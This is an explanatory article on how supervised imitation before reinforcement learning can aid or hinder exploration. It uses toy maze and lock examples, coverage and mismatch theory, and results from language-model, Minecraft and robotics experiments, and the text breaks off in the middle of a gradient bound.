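# How starting from imitation helps or traps later reinforcement learning

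## What it means to start reinforcement learning from imitation

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Imitation learning trains a program to copy recorded behavior, usually that of people or a stronger program, and needs no score. Engineers often train a program by imitation first and then by RL. This is standard practice for language models, and engineers also do it with game-playing programs, robots and power-plant schedulers.

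Starting from imitation can help because a program that starts from nothing may never reach a good outcome, and RL can only reinforce behavior that occurs. But the copied behavior can hold back later learning if it earns some reward and is so dominant that the program hardly ever tries behavior that would earn more.

### A small example

A simple example is a learner in a maze that turns left or right at each of two junctions, and so leaves by one of four exits. Each turn is an *action*. The learner's score at the exit is the *reward*, which is 0.5 for left-left, 1 for right-right, and 0 for the other two. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. One complete walk sampled from the current policy is a *rollout*. For a language model, the actions are tokens (pieces of words), the situation is the prompt plus whatever the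 model has written so far, and a rollout is one whole answer. The reward often comes from a program that checks the final result.

An untrained policy that turns left or right with equal probability reaches each exit on a quarter of walks and earns an average reward of 0.375 per walk. Suppose the recordings all show someone going left-left, and the policy is trained on them until it turns left with probability 0.9 at every junction. It then reaches left-left on 81% of walks and earns 0.415 on average. It starts with a higher average reward than the untrained policy, but it reaches right-right, the best exit, on only 1% of walks.

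If the maze is lengthened to twenty junctions and only one exit gives a reward, imitation becomes the better starting point. The untrained policy finds that exit about once in a million walks. A policy that has learned by imitation to take the correct turn at each junction 90% of the time finds it on about 12% of walks, which gives it plenty of rewards to learn from.

### The two training rules

Behavioral cloning is the plainest form of imitation: it trains a policy to give high probability to the actions in the demonstrations. When the policy is a language model that has already gone through pretraining, people call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) writes the loss for prompts $x$ with demonstrated responses $y$ as

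$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ its weights. Training walks through each demonstration one action at a time and raises the log-probability of whatever the demonstrator did next. An action to which the policy gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Reward appears nowhere in the formula, so a demonstrated mistake counts exactly as much as a demonstrated stroke of genius.

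RL maximizes the average reward of the policy's own rollouts. For answers scored 0 or 1, *Select and Improve* (2026) writes this as a sum over prompts of the expected score, which is simply the chance of a correct answer. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that this average rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

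Here $A(y)$, the advantage, is the rollout's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward on that task. Training raises the log-probability of every action in a rollout if the reward is above the baseline and lowers it if the reward is below.

Behavioral cloning and policy-gradient RL use the same log-probability term in their updates, but they differ in how they weight examples and where the examples come from. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 3*, a page of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on post-training, describes supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen targets as the "all-positive" special case of the policy-gradient update, in which every example gets a positive weight. Behavioral cloning takes its examples from a fixed dataset, while RL samples them from the policy it is training. A behavior that never appears in those samples therefore adds nothing to RL's estimated gradient, however high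 its reward.

Many of the language-model experiments on imitation starts use one policy-gradient method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company's account of its reasoning models, sets out the procedure:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for the same task from the current policy, and score each one.
2. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
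3. Update the policy with these advantages. A clipping rule limits how much the update gains from shifting a rollout's probability far in one step, and a KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting one.

If two of eight rollouts earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and GRPO learns nothing from that task. GRPO therefore needs *reward variance*, the differences in reward between rollouts on one task. In the small maze, a group of eight walks reaches the best exit at least once 90% of the time under the untrained policy, but only 8% of the time under the cloned policy.

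### Measuring spread and reach

*Entropy* is one of two measures of how much room a starting policy leaves for exploration. The more widely the policy spreads its probability across actions, the higher its entropy. It is calculated by multiplying each action's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and flipping the sign. An even choice between left and right has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90 to 10 split has 0.47 bits, and a 99.9 to 0.1 split has about 0.01 bits. A policy that always does the same thing has an entropy of zero. *Entropy collapse* is a fall in entropy so large that rollouts become nearly identical and exploration stops.

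*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts solves a task. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, use a standard estimate for it: sample $n$ rollouts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. With ten rollouts and two correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Pass@1 doesn't show how a policy's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose one policy solves half of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at $k = 32$ the first still scores 0.5 while the second scores nearly 1. GRPO gets a training signal only from the second, because it learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task.

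### Help, harm and no difference

We can judge an imitation start by comparing it with a *control start*, in which the same learner goes through the same RL with the same budget of rollouts and updates, but without the imitation stage. Published experiments have found that an imitation start can reach the same performance sooner than the control, end higher, end lower, or make no difference.

*Vela* (2026) reports a clear gain from adding SFT on records of user behavior to the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before RL. The resulting model, Vela-35B-A3B, reached 66.2 on the VelaBench benchmark after RL, while the original model reached 58.5 with the same RL configuration. The fine-tuned model already scored above 58.5 before RL. The comparison leaves out the resources needed for the SFT stage, which is fair if the demonstrations already exist but less fair if someone has to collect them.

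Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, found the opposite with models that answer questions about images. Adding SFT before GRPO lowered the performance of already instruction-tuned models by 12.7% on average, even though the fine-tuned models began RL with higher rewards. But the SFT did damage before RL began. On six reasoning benchmarks, it lowered one 3-billion-parameter model's average score from 31.8 to 21.6 with 25,000 examples, and to 12.7 with 126,000. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using those demonstrations, but weaker evidence against imitation in general.

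In *PEARL* (2026), which trains language models to turn written problems into mathematical optimization models, a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model reached about the same final performance with or without an extra SFT stage. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), where the model has to build a database and then look facts up in it, the model needed some SFT before RL. When RL started directly from the base model, the model stopped producing valid lookups and relied on what it had memorized. When RL started from different SFT checkpoints, the earlier ones scored lower at first but then caught up, so longer SFT gave only a temporary advantage.

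Any verdict on whether an imitation start helps or traps later RL depends on the step at which the run was stopped. If an imitation start is behind at that step, it may be in a *slow trap*, which more training escapes, or a *permanent* one, which no amount of training escapes. In the maze, the difference between the two is gradual. At a left-turn probability of 0.9, the best exit comes up once in a hundred walks, so RL will probably find it soon. At 0.999, it comes up once in a million, and every update that favors left-left over the empty exits makes it rarer still. The usual output layer of a neural network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so escape is always possible in principle, but it can be too unlikely to happen within any real project's budget.

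The practical way to test whether a gap between two runs is permanent is to train both until their curves flatten. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) trained every RL and SFT run to convergence. A flat curve is still only decent evidence of permanence, because a learner can stay on a plateau for a long time before one lucky rollout moves it off. The evidence is stronger if the probability of the better behavior is visibly shrinking.

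### What "without imitation" means

In games and robotics, the baseline for judging an imitation start is a network with random weights. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play with no human games. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026) gives an example from power scheduling, where a policy decides hour by hour which of 51 generators to run. Policies trained from scratch switched on about twice as many generators as the optimal schedule and cost 39–64% more. Exploration caused this because training randomly flips individual decisions, and running spare generators is an inexpensive way to guard against an accidental shutdown. Cloning the optimal schedules and then applying RL with cautious updates came within 2.6% of the optimum. With ordinary updates, the cloned policy drifted toward running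 too many generators, so the good start helped only because the cautious updates kept the policy near it.

Language models have no comparable blank slate. The control start is the base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human text. As Bansal and colleagues point out, pretraining and SFT share that objective, so the base model is already an imitator, and starting RL "without imitation" only means skipping a further round of it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL with no SFT stage, climbed from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The gain is striking, but a random network would not have started at 15.6%, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model's pretraining data already included reasoning traces.

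Bansal and colleagues measured how much imitation during pretraining matters to later RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL to checkpoints along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL without SFT matched SFT followed by RL when SFT had one solution per problem. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds failed to improve, and the published curves omit those runs. On harder, competition-style problems, RL without SFT fell behind SFT. It caught up once the team added 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining, so more imitation in pretraining made up for the missing SFT.

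*OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training In the Era of RL Scaling* found that base models also differ from one another: Qwen and Llama models of the same 3-billion-parameter size behave very differently under RL. Some of the controls used to test RL without extra SFT are not base models. The *PEARL* model that did fine without extra SFT had already been instruction-tuned. When the same project tried an 8-billion-parameter base model without SFT, training was unstable and performance was poor. A report that SFT was unnecessary therefore has to be read alongside the training the model had already had.

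### Why practitioners disagree

Kang and colleagues collect three positions that seem incompatible. They attribute to DeepSeek the view that SFT is necessary before RL, to Meta the view that too much SFT constrains RL, and to Chen and colleagues the view that RL does better without SFT. The original sources state these views less starkly.

DeepSeek had shown with R1-Zero that RL on reasoning problems could begin without SFT. For the released R1 model, it added a "cold start" of several thousand worked examples to avoid an unstable early phase and to stop the model from mixing languages and writing unreadable reasoning. DeepSeek also observed better performance, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motivation as "primarily product-driven" and says that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of human priors. The paper still calls SFT indispensable to the pipeline as a whole,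 though not to starting RL on reasoning problems, and gives it a crucial role in tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define.

In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its announcement of that model family, Meta warns that SFT and a related method that trains on preferences "can over-constrain the model" and restrict exploration during RL. Meta still used SFT, but it dropped more than half of its SFT data as too easy and fine-tuned lightly on the rest. For its largest model, it dropped 95%. The announcement gives no comparison runs, so this is a report from experience more than a measured effect. Chen and colleagues do have comparison runs, but on models that were already instruction-tuned, and they accept that SFT helps models that cannot yet follow instructions. Kang and colleagues themselves found that for some Qwen3 models, SFT brought no final gain or a loss.

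Sources disagree about what imitation is for. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, holds that SFT teaches form and that RL against a checking program teaches judgment. The RLHF Book page rejects much the same division, describing SFT as the foundation and RL as how the model learns a lot more from there. If SFT supplies only form, a few thousand examples should be enough and more would only add risk, but if it supplies the skills that RL builds on, stopping early leaves the model without some of them.

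At least seven mechanisms could affect whether starting from imitation helps or traps later RL. The demonstrations may give the policy coverage, meaning a meaningful probability of rewarded behavior that the control start would almost never produce. They may change the state distribution, which is how often the learner encounters each situation, and so what it practices. Imitation that goes on too long may remove the variety that RL needs. RL may then keep the policy near its start because rollouts become nearly identical, rewards stop differing, or the KL penalty discourages larger changes. The learner may inherit a convention, one of several workable ways of acting, and keep it because others act the same way or because it learned that way from the demonstrations. It may also copy plain errors. Finally, the network may lose plasticity, the ability to fit new targets after its earlier training.

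## Checking that the starting policy can find reward

RL can only reinforce behavior that occurs, so the starting policy must sometimes get a reward. In *exploration bootstrapping*, imitation makes the first successes common enough for RL to find and reinforce.

### A lock with six dials

Suppose a learner sets the six dials of a combination lock one after another, with ten digits on each dial, and earns a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. Random play gets each dial right with probability 0.1, so it opens the lock once in a million tries on average. A policy cloned from demonstrations that gets each dial right 80% of the time opens it on $0.8^6$, or 26%, of tries. The clone is eight times as likely as random play to get any one dial right, and because this advantage multiplies across all six dials, it opens the lock about 260,000 times as often.

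When training starts from the cloned policy, 91% of GRPO groups of eight contain at least one success and one failure. Each success raises the probability of every digit that led to it, so the next rollouts succeed more often. Once the policy gets each dial right 95% of the time, the lock opens on 74% of tries. With random play, only one group in 125,000 contains a success, so this cycle rarely begins.

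The clone doesn't have to be good to find reward. If it has a 50% chance of getting each dial right, it succeeds once in 64 tries. At 30%, it succeeds once in about 1,400, which is still workable if rollouts take little compute.

The starting policy must give some probability to every necessary action. Suppose the demonstrations come from locks with a different digit on the fourth dial, and the cloned policy gives the correct digit probability zero. The chance of opening the lock is then $0.8^5 \times 0 = 0$, however many rollouts are run. Even if the correct fourth digit has a probability of one in a million, the clone opens the lock only about once in three million tries, which is worse than random play. The clone is still right 80% of the time on each of the other five dials, so a measure of imitation quality that averages over dials would rate it far above random play.

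### Why RL stalls when rewards barely differ

Rare success also weakens the updates themselves, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved. For a prompt $x$, let $V(x)$ be the policy's average reward and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of that reward across rollouts. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\kappa(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

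where $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $\kappa(x)$ is the largest effect that a small change in the weights can have on the network's raw outputs. If $\sigma$ is near zero, so is the expected gradient, and this holds whether the average reward is low, middling or high. On the lock, $\sigma$ is 0.001 for random play and 0.44 for the clone, which makes the ceiling on the gradient 58 times lower for random play. The true gap is far wider, since the inequality only gives an upper limit.

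Poor exploration could also explain this, since a learner that samples only a few answers may miss the good ones. To rule that out, the team built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact expected gradient without sampling. They pretrained each network on several labels per example and then rewarded a single label, which for some examples lay outside the pretrained set. On those examples, RL failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time even with the exact gradient, while supervised training reached one quickly. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that RL needs time on the order of at least $1/\sigma^2$, while SFT needs on the order of $\ln(1/\sigma)$. At $\sigma = 0.001$, ignoring constants, these are 1,000,000 for RL and about 7 for SFT.

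The same thing happened on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text. The pretrained model, T5-base, often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all of its outputs for many questions earned the same low reward. RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, while SFT followed by RL reached 0.537. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus lowered the training reward in every setting tested. A higher learning rate scales up the update for the whole batch, so tasks without reward variance still contribute a negligible share. Extra randomness doesn't help much either, because there are so many possible texts.

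Very little SFT was enough for RL to work well. With 1% of the inputs and 40% of the usual SFT steps, later RL reached 96% of the reward that it reached after full SFT. RL also added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward after an SFT stage as it did without one, so the gains didn't come from SFT alone. A little SFT was probably enough because the model mostly had to learn to attempt the task. The 1% figure comes from particular datasets and models that are tiny by current standards, so it isn't a general recipe, but the inequality doesn't depend on the model being small.

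### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express coverage as a single number, the *coverage coefficient*:

$$C_{cov} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting policy and $\pi^{*}$ is the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_{ref}$. Informally, the coefficient is the number of answers one has to draw from the starting policy before getting a high reward by chance. It is large if $\pi^{*}$ often gives an answer that the starting policy hardly ever gives. When the penalty is weak enough that $\pi^{*}$ opens the lock nearly every time, the coefficient is about 4 for the clone, a million for random play, and three million for the clone with the nearly missing digit.

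Foster and colleagues prove that the coefficient puts a floor under computation. Their argument imagines one hidden answer that earns high reward. The learner can obtain answers only by sampling, either from the starting policy or from the same model with other weights. It can try weight settings blindly until one happens to favor the hidden answer, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of adjustable parameters. Or it can draw about $C_{cov}$ answers from the starting policy until the hidden one appears. With enough parameters, any algorithm that doesn't score a sizable fraction of all possible answers therefore needs at least on the order of

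$$\min\{C_{cov},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$$

samples when rewards lie between 0 and 1, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The exponential term is there because a strong penalty keeps even the best policy close to the start.

This limit applies to generating answers, not scoring them. A learner that deliberately seeks out novel answers can get by with few reward checks even if coverage is poor, which matters if each check takes a human judgment or a laboratory experiment. The same paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many answers and scores only those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored, but the number it has to draw still grows with $C_{cov}$.

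The proof applies to a simplified class of models, roughly networks in which only the last layer is trained, and to a task built to be hard. It also assumes a learner that can only sample whole answers. Under extra assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that exploring one action at a time replaces the ratio for whole answers with a ratio for single actions. For random play on the lock, this reduces the ratio from a million to 10. So poor coverage is a strong warning about ordinary RL, but it doesn't prove that every method would fail.

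### Covering what the demonstrator does

Nobody knows the best behavior in advance, so it is hard to check that a policy covers it. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, ask for something more modest, which is that the policy give reasonable probability to everything the demonstrator does. A policy $\pi$ has *demonstrator action coverage* with parameter $\gamma > 0$ if

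$$\pi_h(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \gamma \cdot \pi^{\beta}_h(a \mid s)$$

for every situation $s$, step $h$ and action $a$, where $\pi^{\beta}$ is the demonstrator. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the policy takes each of the demonstrator's actions at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator does, and may need ten times as many samples to hit on one of them. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that RL will succeed. But on some tasks, RL from a policy that fails it can't even match the demonstrator.

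Cloning can fail this test because it copies only a finite sample of the demonstrator's behavior. In the simplest version, a table of counts, the cloned probability of an action is the share of recorded visits on which the demonstrator took it. Suppose the demonstrator takes a crucial action on 10% of visits to some situation, and the data contain ten visits. There is a 35% chance that the action never appears, in which case the table gives it probability zero. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that such omissions can make it impossible to match the demonstrator using only the clone's actions. For any small gap $\epsilon$, there are tasks where, with fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy restricted to those actions comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator. For a gap of 0.001, that means fewer than 50 demonstrations. More rollouts of the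 clone can't reveal the missing action, because the clone never takes it.

Adding random actions can help a clone find reward it would otherwise miss, but it also disrupts choices the clone had right. On the lock with a missing fourth digit, replacing 5% of the clone's choices with random digits raises the success rate from zero to about one in 760. On the original lock, the same noise cuts success from 26% to 20%. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that on some tasks, noise low enough to preserve the clone's performance leaves so little coverage of the demonstrator's actions that finding them takes a very large number of samples.

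*Posterior behavioral cloning* adds randomness where the demonstrations leave the demonstrator's behavior uncertain. It starts by assuming that the demonstrator could be acting in any way at all, then works out what the demonstrator probably does given the recordings. In a table with $A$ possible actions, one that appears $c$ times in $n$ visits gets probability

$$\frac{c + 1}{n + A}$$

With ten possible actions and ten visits, an unseen action gets a probability of 5% instead of zero. If it is unseen after a thousand visits, it gets 0.1%. The full method mixes a small share of this cautious policy into the ordinary clone. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps cloning's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and comes close to the best coverage possible for any method with that guarantee.

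Robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so counting actions doesn't work. The practical version trains an ensemble of networks, each on a resampled copy of the demonstrations, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It then adds noise to the demonstrated actions, more where the networks disagree more, and trains a policy to imitate the result without needing rewards at this stage.

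The table shows success rates before and after best-of-N sampling. In this method, the policy proposes several actions, a network trained on practice rollouts rates them, and the robot takes the highest-rated one. The simulated tasks used 2,000 practice rollouts and the real ones used 100.

| Task | Cloning: before | Cloning: after | Posterior cloning: before | Posterior cloning: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
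| Libero, 16 kitchen tasks (simulated) | 22.2% | 36.3% | 23.5% | 63.4% |
| Robomimic Lift (simulated) | 71.0% | 68.1% | 69.7% | 81.3% |
| Robomimic Can (simulated) | 43.1% | 76.9% | 44.7% | 84.5% |
| Robomimic Square (simulated) | 17.9% | 54.4% | 18.1% | 56.8% |
| Put corn in pot (real robot) | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Pick up banana (real robot) | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

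The Libero result is the most convincing because the two starting policies were about equally good, yet one improved far more. Cloning with uniform noise fell between them at 47.6%. On Square, the difference with best-of-N is within the margin of error, but an RL method that updates the policy's weights did show a gain, reaching 75% success with about half as many samples. The real-robot result, which used only ten demonstrations, is less convincing because posterior cloning started ahead and each condition had only twenty trials.

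A further test on Lift separated two possible reasons for the gain. The posterior policy might gather better experience during practice, or it might propose better actions to choose from afterwards. Using the ordinary clone for practice and the posterior policy for proposals gave 82.7%, as good as using the posterior policy for both. The reverse combination gave only 29.4%. In this test, the whole benefit came from the wider range of proposals, and there was no evidence that posterior cloning collects more useful data.

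### Minecraft, Klask and a robot arm

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) is the best-known large-scale example of using imitation to bootstrap exploration. It trained a network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video, then trained it with RL to try to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. That takes a long chain of steps, from chopping wood to smelting iron and mining diamonds, and the policy earned a reward for each item along the way. In about 1.3 million episodes, a randomly initialized network earned almost no reward and never learned to reliably collect logs, which is usually the first step. The network that started from imitation reached a reward of about 13 and learned everything up to mining iron ore and building furnaces. It never learned to smelt iron, probably because the cloned policy tried this too rarely, even when it had the materials, for RL to reinforce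 it.

An extra round of cloning before RL, on videos of the first minutes of play, got the policy past the furnace. The reward rose to 25, and the policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal. The extra cloning had made existing skills more frequent, with 2.5 times as many crafting tables, for example, but had taught no new behavior that the researchers could see. A different dataset, of people building houses, improved the clone far more. That clone made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make stone tools, but in preliminary experiments it was the worse start for RL. How well a clone plays is therefore an unreliable guide to how well RL will do from it.

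The Minecraft runs also show that training can destroy coverage that the policy had at the start. The researchers used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its imitation start. When they removed the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the policy obtained only early items such as logs and planks. They attribute this to RL strengthening the first skills while the policy lost later ones that had not yet earned reward. The penalty protected those later skills, although in other settings it can limit how much a policy improves.

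Imitation helps less if the reward itself guides the learner. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) tested this in *KlaskTron-IL* using Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer pegs with magnets and try to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. A player loses if their own peg drops into a goal. They trained policies in simulation from random or cloned starts, with either a sparse reward for goals alone or a dense reward that also guided play between goals. They ran each of the four conditions with five random seeds.

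Under the sparse reward, the cloned start cut the share of episodes that ended with a peg in a goal from 34% to 13%. Two of the five random starts collapsed, with rates of 56% and 49%, while the other three stayed between 18% and 29%. No cloned start went above 24%. Because results varied so much between runs, only the difference in episode length, 98 steps against 136, was statistically clear. Under the dense reward, Sohm and colleagues detected no effect on any measure. An earlier single-seed comparison had suggested that cloning hurt there, but that effect disappeared when they added seeds and changed the opponent, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison based on one run per start.

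A policy can also have coverage in one environment and lack it in another. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Their method runs SFT on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations, then RL in simulation. When they left out the simulated demonstrations, the policy's performance was still near-trivial after more than three million steps of RL. SFT on real demonstrations alone had not prepared the policy to succeed in the simulator, where RL had to find its rewards.

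### When the base model already finds reward

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly from its V3 base model, without SFT, and the result is the standard counterexample to the idea that RL needs an imitation stage first. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a system prompt that asked for a fixed reasoning format and simple rules that rewarded that format and a correct final answer. If the base model had solved every training problem at its starting AIME rate of 15.6%, 74% of groups of eight attempts would have contained a success, giving RL plenty to reinforce. Real problems vary in difficulty, but the model could clearly find reward far more often than the random player at the lock.

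DeepSeek's later use of SFT in R1 fits this reading, because neither SFT stage was meant to help the model find a first reward on mathematics problems. The first stage, the cold start, made the model's reasoning more conversational, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes a round of RL after it that also aimed at consistent language. A larger SFT stage followed that round. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, says this stage used about 800,000 examples, which combined the model's own best outputs with non-reasoning data to consolidate its reasoning and restore its general abilities.

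The early pretraining checkpoints that Bansal and colleagues tested could likewise find reward on grade-school mathematics without SFT. On harder problems, where direct RL lagged behind, they also tried a model four times as large. It started from a higher score but gained no more from RL and didn't close the gap. Adding mathematics text to pretraining helped far more. One would expect this if the obstacle was a lack of relevant behavior to reinforce, and it suggests that a larger base model is a poor substitute for relevant data.

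More rollouts per problem didn't improve the final result either. Bansal and colleagues split training problems into an easy set and a hard set, where the model had solved each hard problem in at most 8 of 64 attempts. They then compared training with 5 and 64 rollouts per problem. Both reached similar performance, but 5 rollouts took less computation, especially on the hard set. Five rollouts miss many successes, but over a long run the policy returns to each problem often enough to find some. The experiment gives little evidence about problems the model almost never solves.

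The project also found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model. After SFT, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which SFT had already raised a lot. Bansal and colleagues conclude that direct RL discovers new solutions while RL after SFT refines known ones. That may be right, but from 10 billion tokens on, both routes ended with similar pass@32, so part of the difference comes from RL starting at a higher pass@32 after SFT.

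SFT alone beat direct RL at pass@8 and pass@32 once the demonstrations included about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, and adding RL after SFT gave the best pass@1. Varied demonstrations can therefore cover solutions that a model's own exploration misses, even if the model already finds some reward. However, SFT lowered average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while direct RL left them almost unchanged.

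### What to measure before training

A few thousand rollouts are usually enough to show whether a policy is ready for RL. They should come from a random sample of the training tasks, with the same environment, prompt, temperature and length limit that RL will use. Bansal and colleagues had to put eight worked examples in the prompt to see what their base checkpoints could do, so a test with a different prompt could easily mislead. The control start should go through the same test to measure how much imitation adds.

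The simplest check is to measure the starting policy's success rate. A low rate alone doesn't show that the policy needs demonstrations, since RL worked, though unreliably, on a pretraining checkpoint that started at about 2%. A policy that fails all 64 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures.

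Pass@k shows whether the planned run is likely to produce a success. The useful values of $k$ are the number of rollouts in one group and the total number per task over the whole run. Bansal and colleagues used 32 rollouts per problem and ten passes through the data, or 320 attempts per problem. A problem that the policy solves 1% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in the first group and a 96% chance over all 320 attempts, even if the policy never improves. Across their checkpoints, a higher pass@k before RL generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards, so pass@k is a sensible way to compare candidate starting policies, though not to predict an exact final score.

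The third thing to count is the share of tasks with any reward variance. Tasks that the policy always solves and tasks that it never solves both lack variance, but only the second kind is a concern, so it helps to report them separately. Razin and colleagues similarly set aside inputs with an average reward above 0.9 and looked at how low the reward standard deviation fell on the rest. Across seven datasets, the lower it fell, the worse RL did relative to SFT.

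Partial rewards can inflate this count. Bansal and colleagues gave a reward of 0.1 for correct formatting. At 4 billion tokens, one failed run had almost the same training reward as a successful run, but its validation reward reached only 10%, all of it from formatting. Variance in the formatting score doesn't show that the policy can find a right answer, so the count should use only the part of the reward that reflects the real goal.

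If most tasks show variance in that part, the policy can already find reward, and an SFT stage needs another justification. If few do, reading the failed rollouts will often show what kind of demonstrations to collect. A model that continues the text instead of answering may need only a small SFT set. A policy that keeps failing at the same step, like the Minecraft player at its furnace, needs demonstrations of that step. One can check this by starting rollouts just before the step, giving the policy everything the step requires, and counting how often it takes the right action.

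## Choosing the situations in which the learner practices

Starting from imitation changes which situations the learner practices in, as well as what it does in them. On the six-dial lock, practice at the last dial helps only when the first five dials are right. Random play gets those five right once in 100,000 tries, while the clone does so in a third of its tries. But a learner could get the same practice without imitation if each try began with the first five dials already set correctly.

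### Measuring the mismatch

The *distribution mismatch coefficient* compares where the learner practices with where the best policy spends its time. The idea goes back to work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define it as

$$D_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where $d^{\pi^*}(s)$ is the share of its time that the best policy spends in situation $s$, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of training rollouts that start there. Later steps count for slightly less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 for each step.

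The best policy for the lock passes through six situations, one per dial, and spends about a sixth of its time in each. If training rollouts start evenly across those six, the coefficient is 1, its lowest possible value. If half start at the first dial and a tenth at each of the others, it is 1.7. If they all start at the first dial, it is infinite. Xiao (2022) points out in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* that the coefficient is finite only if the starting situations include every one that the best policy visits.

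The coefficient matters because it determines how much a small gradient tells you. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

$$\text{shortfall from the best policy} \;\le\; \frac{D_\infty}{1-\gamma}\; G$$

where $G$ is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for any change to the policy. If $D_\infty$ is small, a tiny gradient means that the policy is nearly optimal. If $D_\infty$ is huge, the gradient may be tiny only because the learner hardly ever practices where it is weak. The number of updates needed to guarantee a good policy grows with the square of the coefficient, so doubling the mismatch quadruples it. Xiao later tightened other parts of this limit, but the square remained.

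A sharper version of the inequality replaces the starting situations with all the situations that the current policy visits. The ratio on the lock is then 100,000 for random play and about 3 for the clone. Cloning reduces the mismatch by making the learner act better along the way, whereas restarts change where it begins.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that how fast the natural policy gradient converges doesn't depend on the coefficient, because the method rescales each update to cancel out how often the policy visits each situation. But the proof assumes exact gradients. In practice, the learner estimates gradients from rollouts, and rescaling can't make up for data it never collected.

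### A chain on which the gradient vanishes

Agarwal and colleagues use a chain of $H + 2$ situations to show how bad the mismatch can get. The learner starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and just one of the four actions in each situation leads toward it. Suppose the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 everywhere. On a long enough chain, the size of the gradient is then at most

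$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4}$$

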